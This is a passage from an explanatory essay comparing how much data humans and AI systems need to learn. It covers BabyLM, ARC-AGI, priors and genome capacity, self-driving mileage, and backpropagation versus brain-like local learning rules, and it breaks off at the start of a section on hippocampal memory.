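In 2025 the organisers limited models in the main track to processing one billion words in total, or ten passes over the training text. The 2024 winner was retrained under the same limit, and no main-track entry beat it. The best entry averaged 58.4 on the language tests, compared with 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT. According to the paper's published abstract, the main track beat earlier winners, but the paper's table of scores shows otherwise.

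Gains in other tracks were small. In the 10-million-word track, a model trained on the words it had most trouble predicting scored 58.3, against 57.3 for the best baseline. A new track allowed a larger model to give feedback on the small model's writing, and its winner scored 54.4, against 54.1 for the baseline.

The 2025 tests also covered whether models learn as people do. Some compared the words that slow readers down with the words to which a model gives a low probability. Others compared models' and people's answers about invented words, such as whether the past tense of "veed" should be "ved", "veeded" or "vode". Scores on the past-tense test stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words of training and then began to rise, which may mark a change from memorising verbs to learning a rule.

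The fourth round, in 2026, keeps the limit of ten passes and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. Entrants in the main tracks may now also use image data and feedback from a larger model (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). On 6 May 2026 the best grammar score in any of the three languages was 80.75 per cent, in English, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). The 2024 record of 86.1 per cent dates from before the limit on passes, so the lower score suggests that part of the earlier success came from repetition, not that models have become worse learners.

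### Recordings of real children

BabyLM's training text is a mixture that no child has ever heard. Two other projects used recordings of real children's surroundings. In the first, researchers at New York University mounted a camera on a baby's head and recorded about 250,000 words of speech, one four-hundredth of BabyLM's limit. They gave a neural network single frames from the video together with a transcript of the speech. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* reports that the network was generic, with no built-in clues about how language works. It still learned to connect some words with the things they name.

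The second project used far more sound. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026), an article in the Russian science magazine N + 1, describes a network that learned from recordings of babies' first thousand days. Its vocabulary grew at the pace measured in real children. The network needed both new speech and a rehearsal of past experiences at the end of each training day.

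Both results concern vocabulary, which is only the first step towards conversation, but they suggest that a network can learn some language without trillions of words. It needs that much data to get from first words to the range of a modern chatbot.

### One example of a new character

People can often learn a new concept from a single example. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum measured this in their 2015 paper *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, using a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. A participant saw one unfamiliar character and had to find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 from the same alphabet.

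When asked to recognise a new character from one example, people chose wrongly 4.5 per cent of the time and a standard deep network 13.5 per cent. Lake and his co-authors also wrote a program that treated each character as a series of pen strokes and worked out which strokes had probably produced it. It chose wrongly 3.3 per cent of the time. The program learned each new character from one example, but it had already learned about handwriting from many examples of how people draw the characters of 30 other alphabets.

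The result showed that a machine could match people on one-example learning if its designers gave it the right kind of knowledge. General-purpose networks soon caught up. In 2017, *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* reported an error rate of 1.5 per cent for a network that worked only from pixels, though it had practised on more characters than the 2015 program. In a 2019 review by Lake's group, a leading network that had practised only on the original 30 alphabets was still wrong 13.7 per cent of the time, three times as often as people.

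### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed ARC in 2019 to measure how efficiently a person or program picks up a new skill. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Each puzzle uses a different rule, so memorised answers are of little use.

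For years people were far ahead of machines on the ARC tests. The average person solves about 60 per cent of the harder puzzles in the first version, and language models without reasoning did badly. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 88 per cent, at an estimated 4,500 dollars per puzzle. A year later the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 90.5 per cent for GPT-5.2 Pro at 11.64 dollars per puzzle, nearly 400 times cheaper.

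The foundation had by then released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. The average person in its trials solved 60 per cent of those puzzles, at a cost of about 17 dollars per puzzle in payments to participants. Models scored in the low single digits in March 2025, but by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent at 13.62 dollars per puzzle. On both versions, machines are now more accurate than the average person at a similar or lower cost, though a group of people working on the same puzzles can solve nearly all of them.

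The third version of ARC-AGI, released in March 2026, replaces grids with small video games that come without instructions, and scores players partly on how few actions they need. At its release, the best models scored below 1 per cent, while people could finish every game. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from almost nothing to 84.6 per cent in 11 months, so a score at release is a poor guide to what models can do within a year.

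It is also unclear how much of the early gap came from learning. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), by Keya Hu and colleagues, points out that a language model receives each grid as a string of symbols. Two squares that touch vertically may be far apart in that string, so the model has to reconstruct a layout that a person can see. Hu and colleagues treated the puzzles as pictures instead. Their image network had about 18 million parameters and was trained without any text. They trained it on ARC's practice puzzles, on extra examples generated from the same rules, and briefly on the examples in each test puzzle. It solved 54.5 per cent of the puzzles in ARC's first version, and a combination of such networks solved 60.4 per cent, about as many as the average person.

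If such a small network can match the average person, the low scores of much larger language models were partly due to the format of the puzzles. But the network needed hundreds of thousands of generated examples first, so it isn't a clean case of learning from three. It also solved only about a tenth of ARC-AGI-2. People don't start from nothing either, since they come to the puzzles with years of experience of shapes and colours.

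### People and networks with equal practice

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, gave people and neural networks the same lessons. They asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into "good" and "bad". The eight bugs varied in body pattern, antennae and wings, with two forms of each. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two were exceptions. Each person had 240 trials and learned after each one whether the answer was right.

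Rubruck and colleagues then trained a small network for each participant on the same 240 trials in the same order. The networks learned much as the people did, mastering the simple rule first and doing worse than chance on the exceptions early on because they applied the rule to them. When the bugs came in random order, the typical network passed 60 per cent accuracy after 48 trials on the ordinary bugs and 144 on the exceptions.

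Some participants saw few exceptions at first and more later, while others saw them in the opposite order. The table gives the share of learners who ended up using both the rule and its exceptions:

| Order of the trials | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions become more common | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Random order | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions become rarer | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The similar speed is less surprising given that Rubruck and colleagues chose the network settings that best matched human accuracy. They tried a range of settings, including how much the parameters change after each trial and how much random noise affects the network. They also assumed that the networks would lapse on 30 per cent of trials. A network tuned only to learn quickly might have needed fewer trials than people. The networks also received the three features as numbers, while people had to find them in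 a picture.

A second experiment, with 1,027 new participants, gives stronger evidence because it tested the networks without refitting any settings except the lapse rates. Participants first learned either a one-feature rule or a rule that combined two features, and then sorted the bugs. Starting with simple cases raised the share who learned the exceptions from 41.7 to 78.8 per cent after the one-feature rule, but only from 51.4 to 73.4 per cent after the harder rule. The networks showed the same pattern.

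Rubruck and colleagues suggest that a gradual curriculum helps learners who have settled on too simple a rule and stopped paying attention to other features. That might explain why curricula work in this experiment but mostly failed in BabyLM, where a network starts without such a rule. The explanation is untested for language, and the experiment used only eight bugs. It does show that a network can learn from scratch at a human pace when the task is small enough.

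### Learning from experiments

A trained model can also use new information more efficiently than people do. In October 2026 Jaffe and Sherburn published *TasteVal*, which uses eight open-ended problems in AI research to test how well a researcher chooses experiments. The person or model being tested designs experiments, interprets the results and plans the next ones, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for everyone. The score depends on how much computing the experiments use to reach a good result.

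Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with this computing as the best human attempt on each problem. This is a demanding comparison, since the best attempts could come from different experts. The efficiency of models on the test has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would have matched the best human attempts less than four months before Opus 5.5.

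Experiments are a researcher's data, so needing fewer of them is a kind of sample efficiency, and the model is ahead on this measure. The test covers only AI research, a field in which companies have strong reasons to make their models good. It also leaves out the data used in training. Opus 5.5 had already been trained on far more papers than any expert could read in a lifetime, which probably helped it guess which experiments were worth running.

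## What a learner knows before the lesson starts

Like a trained model, a person comes to most tasks prepared, with a brain shaped by evolution and years of experience of the world. Many of the neural networks in these comparisons start with random parameters. A common reply to the word counts is that this preparation explains the human advantage. If so, people learn less efficiently than they seem to, because the usual counts leave out most of what prepared them.

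### Priors

A prior is what a learner knows or assumes before it sees the data of a new task. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next, but a formula with five adjustable numbers can fit the first four terms perfectly and give 42, or any other number, as the fifth. People reject 42 because they assume that simple rules are more likely.

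We can measure the value of a prior by the number of examples it saves. Suppose a learner has to find the right rule among 1,024 equally likely ones, and each example rules out half of those that remain. It needs ten examples, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. A learner whose experience has already narrowed the list to eight rules needs only three. But if the right rule isn't among those eight, more examples won't help that learner find it.

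### A video game without familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on priors by taking them away. They built a simple browser game in which a character climbs ladders and jumps between platforms, avoids spikes and an angry pink blob, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Players knew only that they should finish quickly with the arrow keys. Each version of the game had 120 new players. The layout and the shortest route never changed, but the versions differed in how things looked or behaved:

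| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background texture makes platforms and ladders hard to pick out | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the background texture, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
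| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the last version, players wandered almost at random and visited nine times as many positions as in the original. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Those who gave up would probably have taken longer than those who finished, so the 20-minute average may be too low.

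Hiding the cues might simply have made the game harder for any learner. To check, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program, which had no knowledge of keys or ladders, on similar versions of a smaller game. Disguising the objects, platforms and ladders made no significant difference to the program. It took nearly twice as long when similar things looked different, probably because its type of network is built to treat a pattern the same way anywhere on the screen.

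Forty people finished the smaller game in just under a minute, using about 3,000 key inputs, while the program needed about 4 million. With unfamiliar pictures, another forty people needed 6,500 inputs and the program still needed about 4 million, so the human advantage fell from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. If players in the 20-minute version pressed keys at the same rate, they used about 60,000 inputs. That is roughly 65 times fewer than the program needed for the smaller game, and the larger game these people played was too hard for the program.

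Familiar visual cues therefore explain much of the human advantage in this game, but not all of it. Some of the rest comes from priors the experiment left in place, such as knowing that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left, and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled controls, and found it extremely hard to finish even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

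Priors can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, assuming she was the goal. Reaching her ended the game before they found any of the hidden rewards. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### How much a genome can hold

Some priors come from childhood and others are inborn. Babies treat objects as connected wholes by the age of two months, but they can't reliably tell a walkable step from a cliff until about 18 months. Many animals need much less experience. Zador notes that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea.

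Some people therefore argue that evolution is the human equivalent of pretraining, so a fair count of human data should include the experience of countless ancestors. But everything that a child inherits through its genes has to fit in the genome, and Zador calculates that the genome is far too small to describe a trained brain:

1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, or two bits, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.
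2. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits.
3. A list of where all the synapses go would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes. That is roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome.

This list leaves out the strengths of the synapses, which would add another 59 terabytes. Most connections are short, which makes the list more compact. But even if each neuron connected only to cells among 10,000 neighbours, naming each partner would take about 13 bits, and the list would still be more than 200,000 times too long to fit in the genome, which also has to encode the rest of the body.

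The genome of the worm *C. elegans* has room to specify every connection between its 302 neurons. A complete table of which neurons connect to which would take about 90,000 bits, and the genome can hold about 200 million.

*The data black hole at the center of AI* makes the same objection to treating evolution as pretraining, noting that the parameters of leading models take up terabytes. The analogy is still partly right, because natural selection has acted on an enormous number of lives, and even a small amount of information can be valuable if it is the right information.

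### Rules for wiring a brain

Zador argues that the genome holds rules for connecting neurons instead of a list of connections. The single rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. The cortex seems to consist of many copies of similar small circuits, which would also save space in the genome.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a short set of rules can produce a useful network. They trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, and gave each unit a label made of ones and zeros. A second network, with about 2,000 parameters, learned to predict the strength of each connection from the labels of the two units it joined. Shuvaev and colleagues then rebuilt the large network from these predictions, trained it a little more, and repeated the cycle.

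After 322-fold compression of the large network, the final rebuilt network recognised 94 per cent of new digits before any further training. A fully trained network managed about 98 per cent, and random guessing would score 10 per cent. With 1,038-fold compression, the rebuilt network still recognised 79 per cent. On a harder task with colour photographs, 92-fold compression gave 76 per cent, compared with 89 per cent after full training.

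The Transmitter attributes animals' modest need for data to this kind of inheritance, and suggests that AI systems could learn from far less data by copying it. The experiment only partly supports this, because the compressed networks started with better scores but then learned no faster than networks that started from scratch. A network that inherited its wiring from the digit task learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random parameters. On photographs, inherited early layers did help with a related task, reading house numbers. The compression was also much weaker than the roughly 600,000-fold compression that a human genome would need.

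### Built-in rewards

A genome could also supply the goals of learning. Developers usually train networks on a simple signal, such as how well a language model predicts the next token. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone, who once worked on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, told Patel his hunch that evolution gave brains many specific training signals, which act on different regions at different stages of development.

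Such rewards would take up little space in the genome. Patel compared each one to a line of computer code and imagined a thousand of them. At 100 characters a line, that would be 100 kilobytes, or about 1/7,500 of the genome.

Marblestone draws on a theory by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. According to Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning part produces little of use at birth. The steering part is mostly fixed and provides reflexes, as well as rewards for things like food, warmth, play and exploration.

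The theory also explains how learned ideas could come to trigger inborn reactions. A person may have an innate reflex to flinch from something small and dark that moves quickly towards them. Some neurons learn to predict the flinch from what the learning part of the brain represented just before it. Eventually the word "spider" alone can trigger the reaction, although no gene contains anything about words.

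The evidence for this theory is indirect. A 2023 study of mouse brains found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where inherited wiring should be most detailed if the theory is right. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, and each kind sends signals to a different part of the fly's learning centre. When a young songbird practises, some of its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the song it learned from an older bird. These findings suggest that brains have many internal rewards, but they don't show how much these rewards reduce the data needed for learning.

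Game-playing programs provide a more direct test. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, a player has to do many things right before scoring any points, so a program that learns only from its score has almost nothing to learn from. Programmers can add a curiosity reward for reaching situations that the program predicted badly. Dubey and colleagues' small game gave a reward only at the end. Two methods without curiosity did not come close to finishing it in 10 million steps, while a curiosity-driven program finished it in about 4 million. Google DeepMind's Agent57, which also got rewards for novelty, beat the standard human scores on all 57 Atari games in a common benchmark, including Montezuma's Revenge.

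One simple built-in reward can therefore let a program succeed where it had failed, but 4 million inputs is still over a thousand times as many as people needed. Curiosity makes a program look for something new, while a person can also guess that a key opens a door.

### Data from the senses

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, which word counts leave out. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated how much visual data a four-year-old has received. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, and he assumed each carries 10 bytes a second. Over 16,000 waking hours, that comes to about 1,150 terabytes. He compared this with 10 trillion tokens of text, which at two bytes each is about 20 terabytes, so the child's total is about 57 times as large.

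LeCun's figure for each fibre is probably too high. Koch and colleagues measured signals from the retinas of guinea pigs in 2006, and their results imply about 10 bits a second per fibre in people, an eighth of what he assumed. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the second may add only about 20 per cent more information. With both corrections, the eyes send 12 million bits a second. A child has been awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of 12, so the total by then is 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes.

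Text collections have also grown. The largest that developers of open models have reported are about 40 trillion tokens. How the child's data compares depends on how one measures text:

| Measure of the text | Size of the text | Child's visual data, relative to the text |
|---|---|---|
| 40 trillion tokens, 16 bits each as stored | 80 terabytes | about 4 times |
| 40 trillion tokens, 4 bits of information each | 20 terabytes | 15 times |
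| 200 trillion tokens, 4 bits of information each | 100 terabytes | 3 times |

The 4-bit figure reflects how predictable text is. A token is about four characters long, and each character carries only about one bit of new information because readers can often guess the next letter. Vision is also repetitive. A child who looks at the same kitchen wall every morning learns little from it after the first few times, but the 300 terabytes include every repetition.

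By this count, a 12-year-old has received more data than a language model. But Patel puts a person's total by adulthood, including the senses, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 4 bits per token, 300 terabytes would be 600 trillion tokens, thousands of times his figure. He doesn't show his calculation. A gap this large suggests that nobody has a good way to measure how much of what people see is useful for learning.

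Blindness provides a better test than counting. Patel and Byrnes both point out that people born blind, and people who are both blind and deaf, are generally as intelligent as everyone else. Byrnes thinks over 99 per cent of sensory data is visual, though he says the calculation is controversial. If so, a child born blind receives about 3 terabytes by the age of 12, less than a sixth of the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still develop full general intelligence.

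This is strong evidence that people aren't intelligent simply because of the amount of data that reaches their eyes. It doesn't show that sensory experience is unnecessary, since a blind child still has touch, movement and usually hearing. The share of data that comes from these other senses is uncertain, but another estimate suggests that they might provide about as much as vision. In that case, a blind child would still receive about 15 times as much data as the 40 trillion tokens contain.

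What the senses teach may matter more than how much data they carry. A child who has seen horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from one picture, because the word names a combination of things the child already knows. A model trained only on text has to work out what a zebra is from the words used around "zebra".

### Learning from examples in the input

A trained language model has priors too, and in-context learning lets it use them to pick up a task from a few examples. For instance, a model might be told that 3 blick is 10 and 5 blick is 16, then asked for 2 blick. A good model answers 7, because multiplying by three and adding one fits both examples.

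The learning takes place in the values the network calculates as it reads. In each layer, an operation called attention combines the values for the current token with those from earlier tokens, giving more weight to tokens with higher relevance scores. The earlier examples therefore affect how the network processes the question. Some researchers have argued that this amounts to a small round of training inside the network, but others dispute it.

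Pretraining leaves a model much like the learner who had narrowed 1,024 rules to eight. It makes some patterns far more likely than others, and the model uses the examples to choose among them. A leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its instructions once. Models have also overtaken the average person on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whose puzzles usually give about three examples each.

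A language model can look extremely wasteful or very efficient, depending on when we start counting the data it learns from. It needs trillions of tokens if we count from random parameters, but may need three examples if we count from the end of pretraining. The starting point matters just as much for people, since a 20-year-old who learns a card game in ten minutes already has 20 years of experience.

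In-context learning has limits that human learning doesn't. When a conversation ends, the model loses what it learned unless someone saves it and puts it back into the input. The input also has a maximum length, so a model can't learn a job this way over several years. For skills that don't fit in a prompt, Patel's point about the hundreds of experts behind each one still holds, and a head start cannot fully explain it.

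### Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, by Patel's estimate, or 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's taxis had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In late October the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, put the total at over 300 million, as 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026) reported. The total grows by 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so it was probably already well above 200 million in August.

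Waymo's cars have driven 300 million miles, 500,000 times the teenager's 600. But the teenager has spent 16 years learning how objects move, what pedestrians tend to do and how to judge distance. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 93,000 hours. If Waymo's cars averaged 20 miles an hour, they have driven for 15 million hours, only about 160 times as long as the teenager has been awake.

Patel puts the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, even after including those 16 years. Other data can explain why that figure is higher than Waymo's 160-fold ratio. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At the same speed, that would take 5,400 times the teenager's waking hours. Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, and each billion adds 50 million hours. Much of a childhood has little to do with driving. If only an eighth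 of those waking hours taught anything useful, Waymo's ratio would rise to about 1,300.

None of these figures is exactly how much data a car needs to drive. Waymo's autonomous miles include every taxi trip, most of them by cars that could already drive, and companies don't have to train on every mile. The cars also meet a higher standard than a new driver does. Waymo says they are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). A teenager with 20 hours of practice is a much worse driver than that, and some of the extra data accounts for the difference. A hazard that occurs once in a million miles would turn up about 300 times in Waymo's record, and most new drivers would never have met it.

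Self-driving software also has to run on a computer small enough for a car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory. If a driving model filled all of it with 4-bit parameters, it would have 32 billion, about 3,000 times fewer than the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Smaller models generally need more data to reach the same performance, so this limit may explain part of the gap. The difference in size is really smaller, because a driver doesn't use the whole brain to drive, and because image networks can apply one set of parameters across the whole picture, while the visual cortex needs separate synapses for each part.

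Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's driving practice with Waymo's training data without counting the teenager's earlier life. But he argues that giving a machine an equivalent childhood would not solve the problem. He says that no existing general-purpose learning program could learn to drive from 30 hours of practice in a real car, even after 18 years' worth of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading. If one could, somebody would have done it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

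One reply is that such a program might work but be too large for a car's computer, though Byrnes disagrees. Another participant in the same online discussion gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current car computers. Two years of driving around the clock is about 17,500 hours, which is far less time than a teenager has been awake but almost 900 times as long as they have practised driving.

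Nobody has tried this, so the estimate is a guess. Byrnes is right that no such driver exists today, so priors have not yet closed the gap in practice. That is weaker evidence that known methods could never close it, because companies had good reasons to build something that would fit in a car.

### Controlling robots

Patel points out that people can also learn within hours to operate almost any humanoid robot or robot arm by remote control. He concludes that poor learning by AI, not robot hardware, keeps robots from doing all kinds of useful work. In June 2026 he wrote that even the millions of hours of demonstrations collected so far were not enough for complex, open-ended tasks.

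The operator already knows what cups and doors are and what the job is for, and has years of practice at moving their own hands. Counting that earlier experience doesn't eliminate the difference, because a million hours of demonstrations is about 11 times the 93,000 hours that a 16-year-old has been awake, and much of that time didn't involve handling objects.

A general language model has also learned about cups and doors, from text. If that knowledge carried over to moving a body, a robot using the model might need far fewer demonstrations. Text is less likely to teach it how hard to grip a cup, which the operator learned as a small child.

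## How brains learn and which parts machines have copied

A head start explains much of why people need less data than machines, but a robot's operator also seems to learn more from each hour of practice than the robot does. This may be partly because of how brains learn. They change their synapses, store single events, go over old experience, imagine outcomes, look for the information they need, and keep old skills while learning new ones. Engineers have copied each of these to some extent.

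### Changing synapses

When a learner gets something wrong, it has to work out which connections to change and in which direction. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Artificial networks solve it with an algorithm called backpropagation. Suppose a network has one input, one middle unit and one output, joined by two parameters, 0.5 and 3. The input is 2 and the correct answer is 5.

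1. The network multiplies 2 by 0.5, which puts 1 in the middle unit. It multiplies that by 3, so the output is 3, which is 2 too low.
2. The algorithm starts with the parameter nearest the output. Its input was 1, so its share of the blame is 2 × 1, or 2.
3. It then works backwards to the other parameter. That parameter's input was 2, and the later parameter tripled its effect, so its share is 2 × 3 × 2, or 12.
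4. The algorithm changes each parameter by a small fraction of its share. With a fraction of one-hundredth, the parameters become 0.62 and 3.02, and the output rises to 3.74.

In a large network, one backward pass finds the share of every parameter, however many billions there are.

Brains probably can't do this directly. The third step uses the strength of one connection to update another, and sends the error back along the path the signal took. *Grand Challenge at the Frontiers of Synaptic Neuroscience* notes that information presumably can't travel backwards across synapses, and that brains keep working while they learn. Neuroscientists have therefore looked for local rules, which change a synapse using only signals available at that synapse.

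The best-known local rule dates from 1949, when the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger if it repeatedly helps one neuron make another fire. Experiments in the 1990s showed that timing matters too. Many synapses strengthen if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaken if it fires just after. These measurements are strong evidence that synapses can follow local rules, but no single rule describes all synapses. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (Feng and Du, 2026) describes imaging studies in mice in which different branches of the same neuron followed different rules.

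A purely Hebbian synapse has no information about whether the final result was right. Some neurons release dopamine across large areas when things go better than expected, which could signal to synapses that a recent change helped. But many synapses share this signal, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Backpropagation gives each unit roughly its own correction, which makes learning faster.

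Some evidence suggests that neurons also get individual feedback. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* reports teaching signals that differed between neurons in animals learning to control a device with their brain activity. The signals appeared in the dendrites, where they could stay separate from ordinary input. However, the paper says it is still unknown how the brain solves credit assignment. Spikes may also help. According to *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, a spike travels back from the cell body into the dendrites, more strongly into branches that have just been active, which could mark the synapses that contributed.

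### Predictive coding as a bridge

Predictive coding is one proposal for how a brain could approximate backpropagation with local signals. Each layer of neurons predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and learning reduces the mismatches. Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, describe a version that can learn the same task as the tiny network above:

1. The network holds its input at 2 and its output at the correct answer, 5. The middle unit starts at 1, the value that the input predicts.
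2. The middle unit's value of 1 predicts an output of 3, so the output has a mismatch of 2. The middle unit has no mismatch yet.
3. The middle unit shifts its own value to make the sum of the squared mismatches as small as possible. It settles at 1.6, which leaves mismatches of 0.6 at the middle unit and 0.2 at the output.
4. Each parameter then changes in proportion to the mismatch at its far end multiplied by its own input. That gives 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, for the first parameter and 0.2 × 1.6, or 0.32, for the other.

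Both parameters increase, as they did under backpropagation. The middle unit's mismatch is three times the output's, the same ratio that backpropagation gets by multiplying the error by 3. Mohammadi and Ororbia note that a settled predictive coding network always reproduces backpropagation's error signals in this way. The network uses only messages between neighbours, but the message from the output back to the middle unit still has to be scaled by 3, so a brain would need return connections whose strengths roughly match the forward ones.

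Settling takes time because information about the correct answer moves back only one layer per step, and the signal fades with depth because each step multiplies it by a small number. If that number is 0.1, the first correction to reach a layer ten steps from the output is about a ten-billionth of its original size. Mohammadi and Ororbia added direct connections that carry the output error to hidden layers in one step, and trained networks of up to 128 layers, but tested them only on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) had already reached more than 100 layers on simple tasks, and describes scaling to large collections of photographs as the main challenge.

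### Do local rules learn as well?

On harder tasks, local rules still do worse than backpropagation. *The Price of Locality* (2026) compared the two on 108-layer networks that sort small photographs, and Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, collected the best published result for each family of rules. The ImageNet row compares a local method called Forward-Forward with a standard 50-layer network:

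| Test | Backpropagation | Local learning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of small photograph) | 80.2% | 72.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 kinds) | 67.2% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds) | 76.2% | 26.2% |

Al Mubasher and Awad found no strictly local rule that matches backpropagation on full ImageNet or on a GPT-class language model. A strictly local rule sends no error signal back through the network. Some methods that relax only part of backpropagation do much better. Weight Mirror, which learns its return connections instead of copying the forward ones, comes within half a percentage point of backpropagation on ImageNet. This suggests that brains could do without exact copies of their forward connections, but that learning in a deep network needs some kind of error signal for each neuron or layer. Predictive coding can match backpropagation on small photographs, but one version that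 does so uses about 100 times as much computing.

In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) tested a partly local training method on language models. They split models with about 125 million and 400 million parameters into blocks and used backpropagation only within each block, so no error signal crossed between blocks. All models of a given size were trained on the same number of tokens. With four blocks, the best version of the larger model gave the correct next token a typical probability of 8.4 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent for ordinary training. The later blocks barely improved on the first block's predictions, because each block learned to predict the next token by itself instead of producing information useful to the others.

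With four blocks, the method cut the memory needed on each device from 29 gigabytes to about 15, and devices no longer had to send errors back to one another. But the extra prediction circuits in the best version added 48 per cent to the computing needed for training.

Predictive coding might run faster on chips designed for it. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (Oh, 2026) proposes a chip with one core per neuron. Updating a layer of 1,000 neurons would take on the order of 1,000 clock cycles, compared with a million if a processor handled the connections one by one. The advantage is theoretical, and the real gain would be smaller because GPUs already handle thousands of connections at once.

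Another way to test a learning rule is to see whether it produces brain-like networks. Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026), in *Local learning is all you need*, trained predictive coding networks on video and compared their responses to 515 pictures with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. Their main network, which learned by local rules, resembled the human visual cortex more closely than two standard vision networks in 7 of 14 comparisons and less closely in none. But versions of the same network that used backpropagation also did better than the standard networks in 16 of 28 comparisons and worse in 2. The versions that most closely followed the original theory of predictive coding did worse in 21 of 28. So resembling the cortex doesn't show that a network learns by the same rule.

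None of these results suggests that local rules are why people need so little data. In Moon and colleagues' experiment, models trained with local rules learned less from the same text. Mohammadi and Ororbia cite work in which predictive coding beat backpropagation when data arrived one example at a time, but those networks were much smaller than modern language models. The brain may still use a better rule that nobody has found.

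### Storing an event in one go

Backpropagation changes parameters in tiny steps, but a person can remember a car crash for decades after seeing it once. This kind of memory depends on the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each side of the brain. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison kept most of his older memories and could still learn skills such as drawing while looking in a mirror, but he formed almost no new lasting memories of events.

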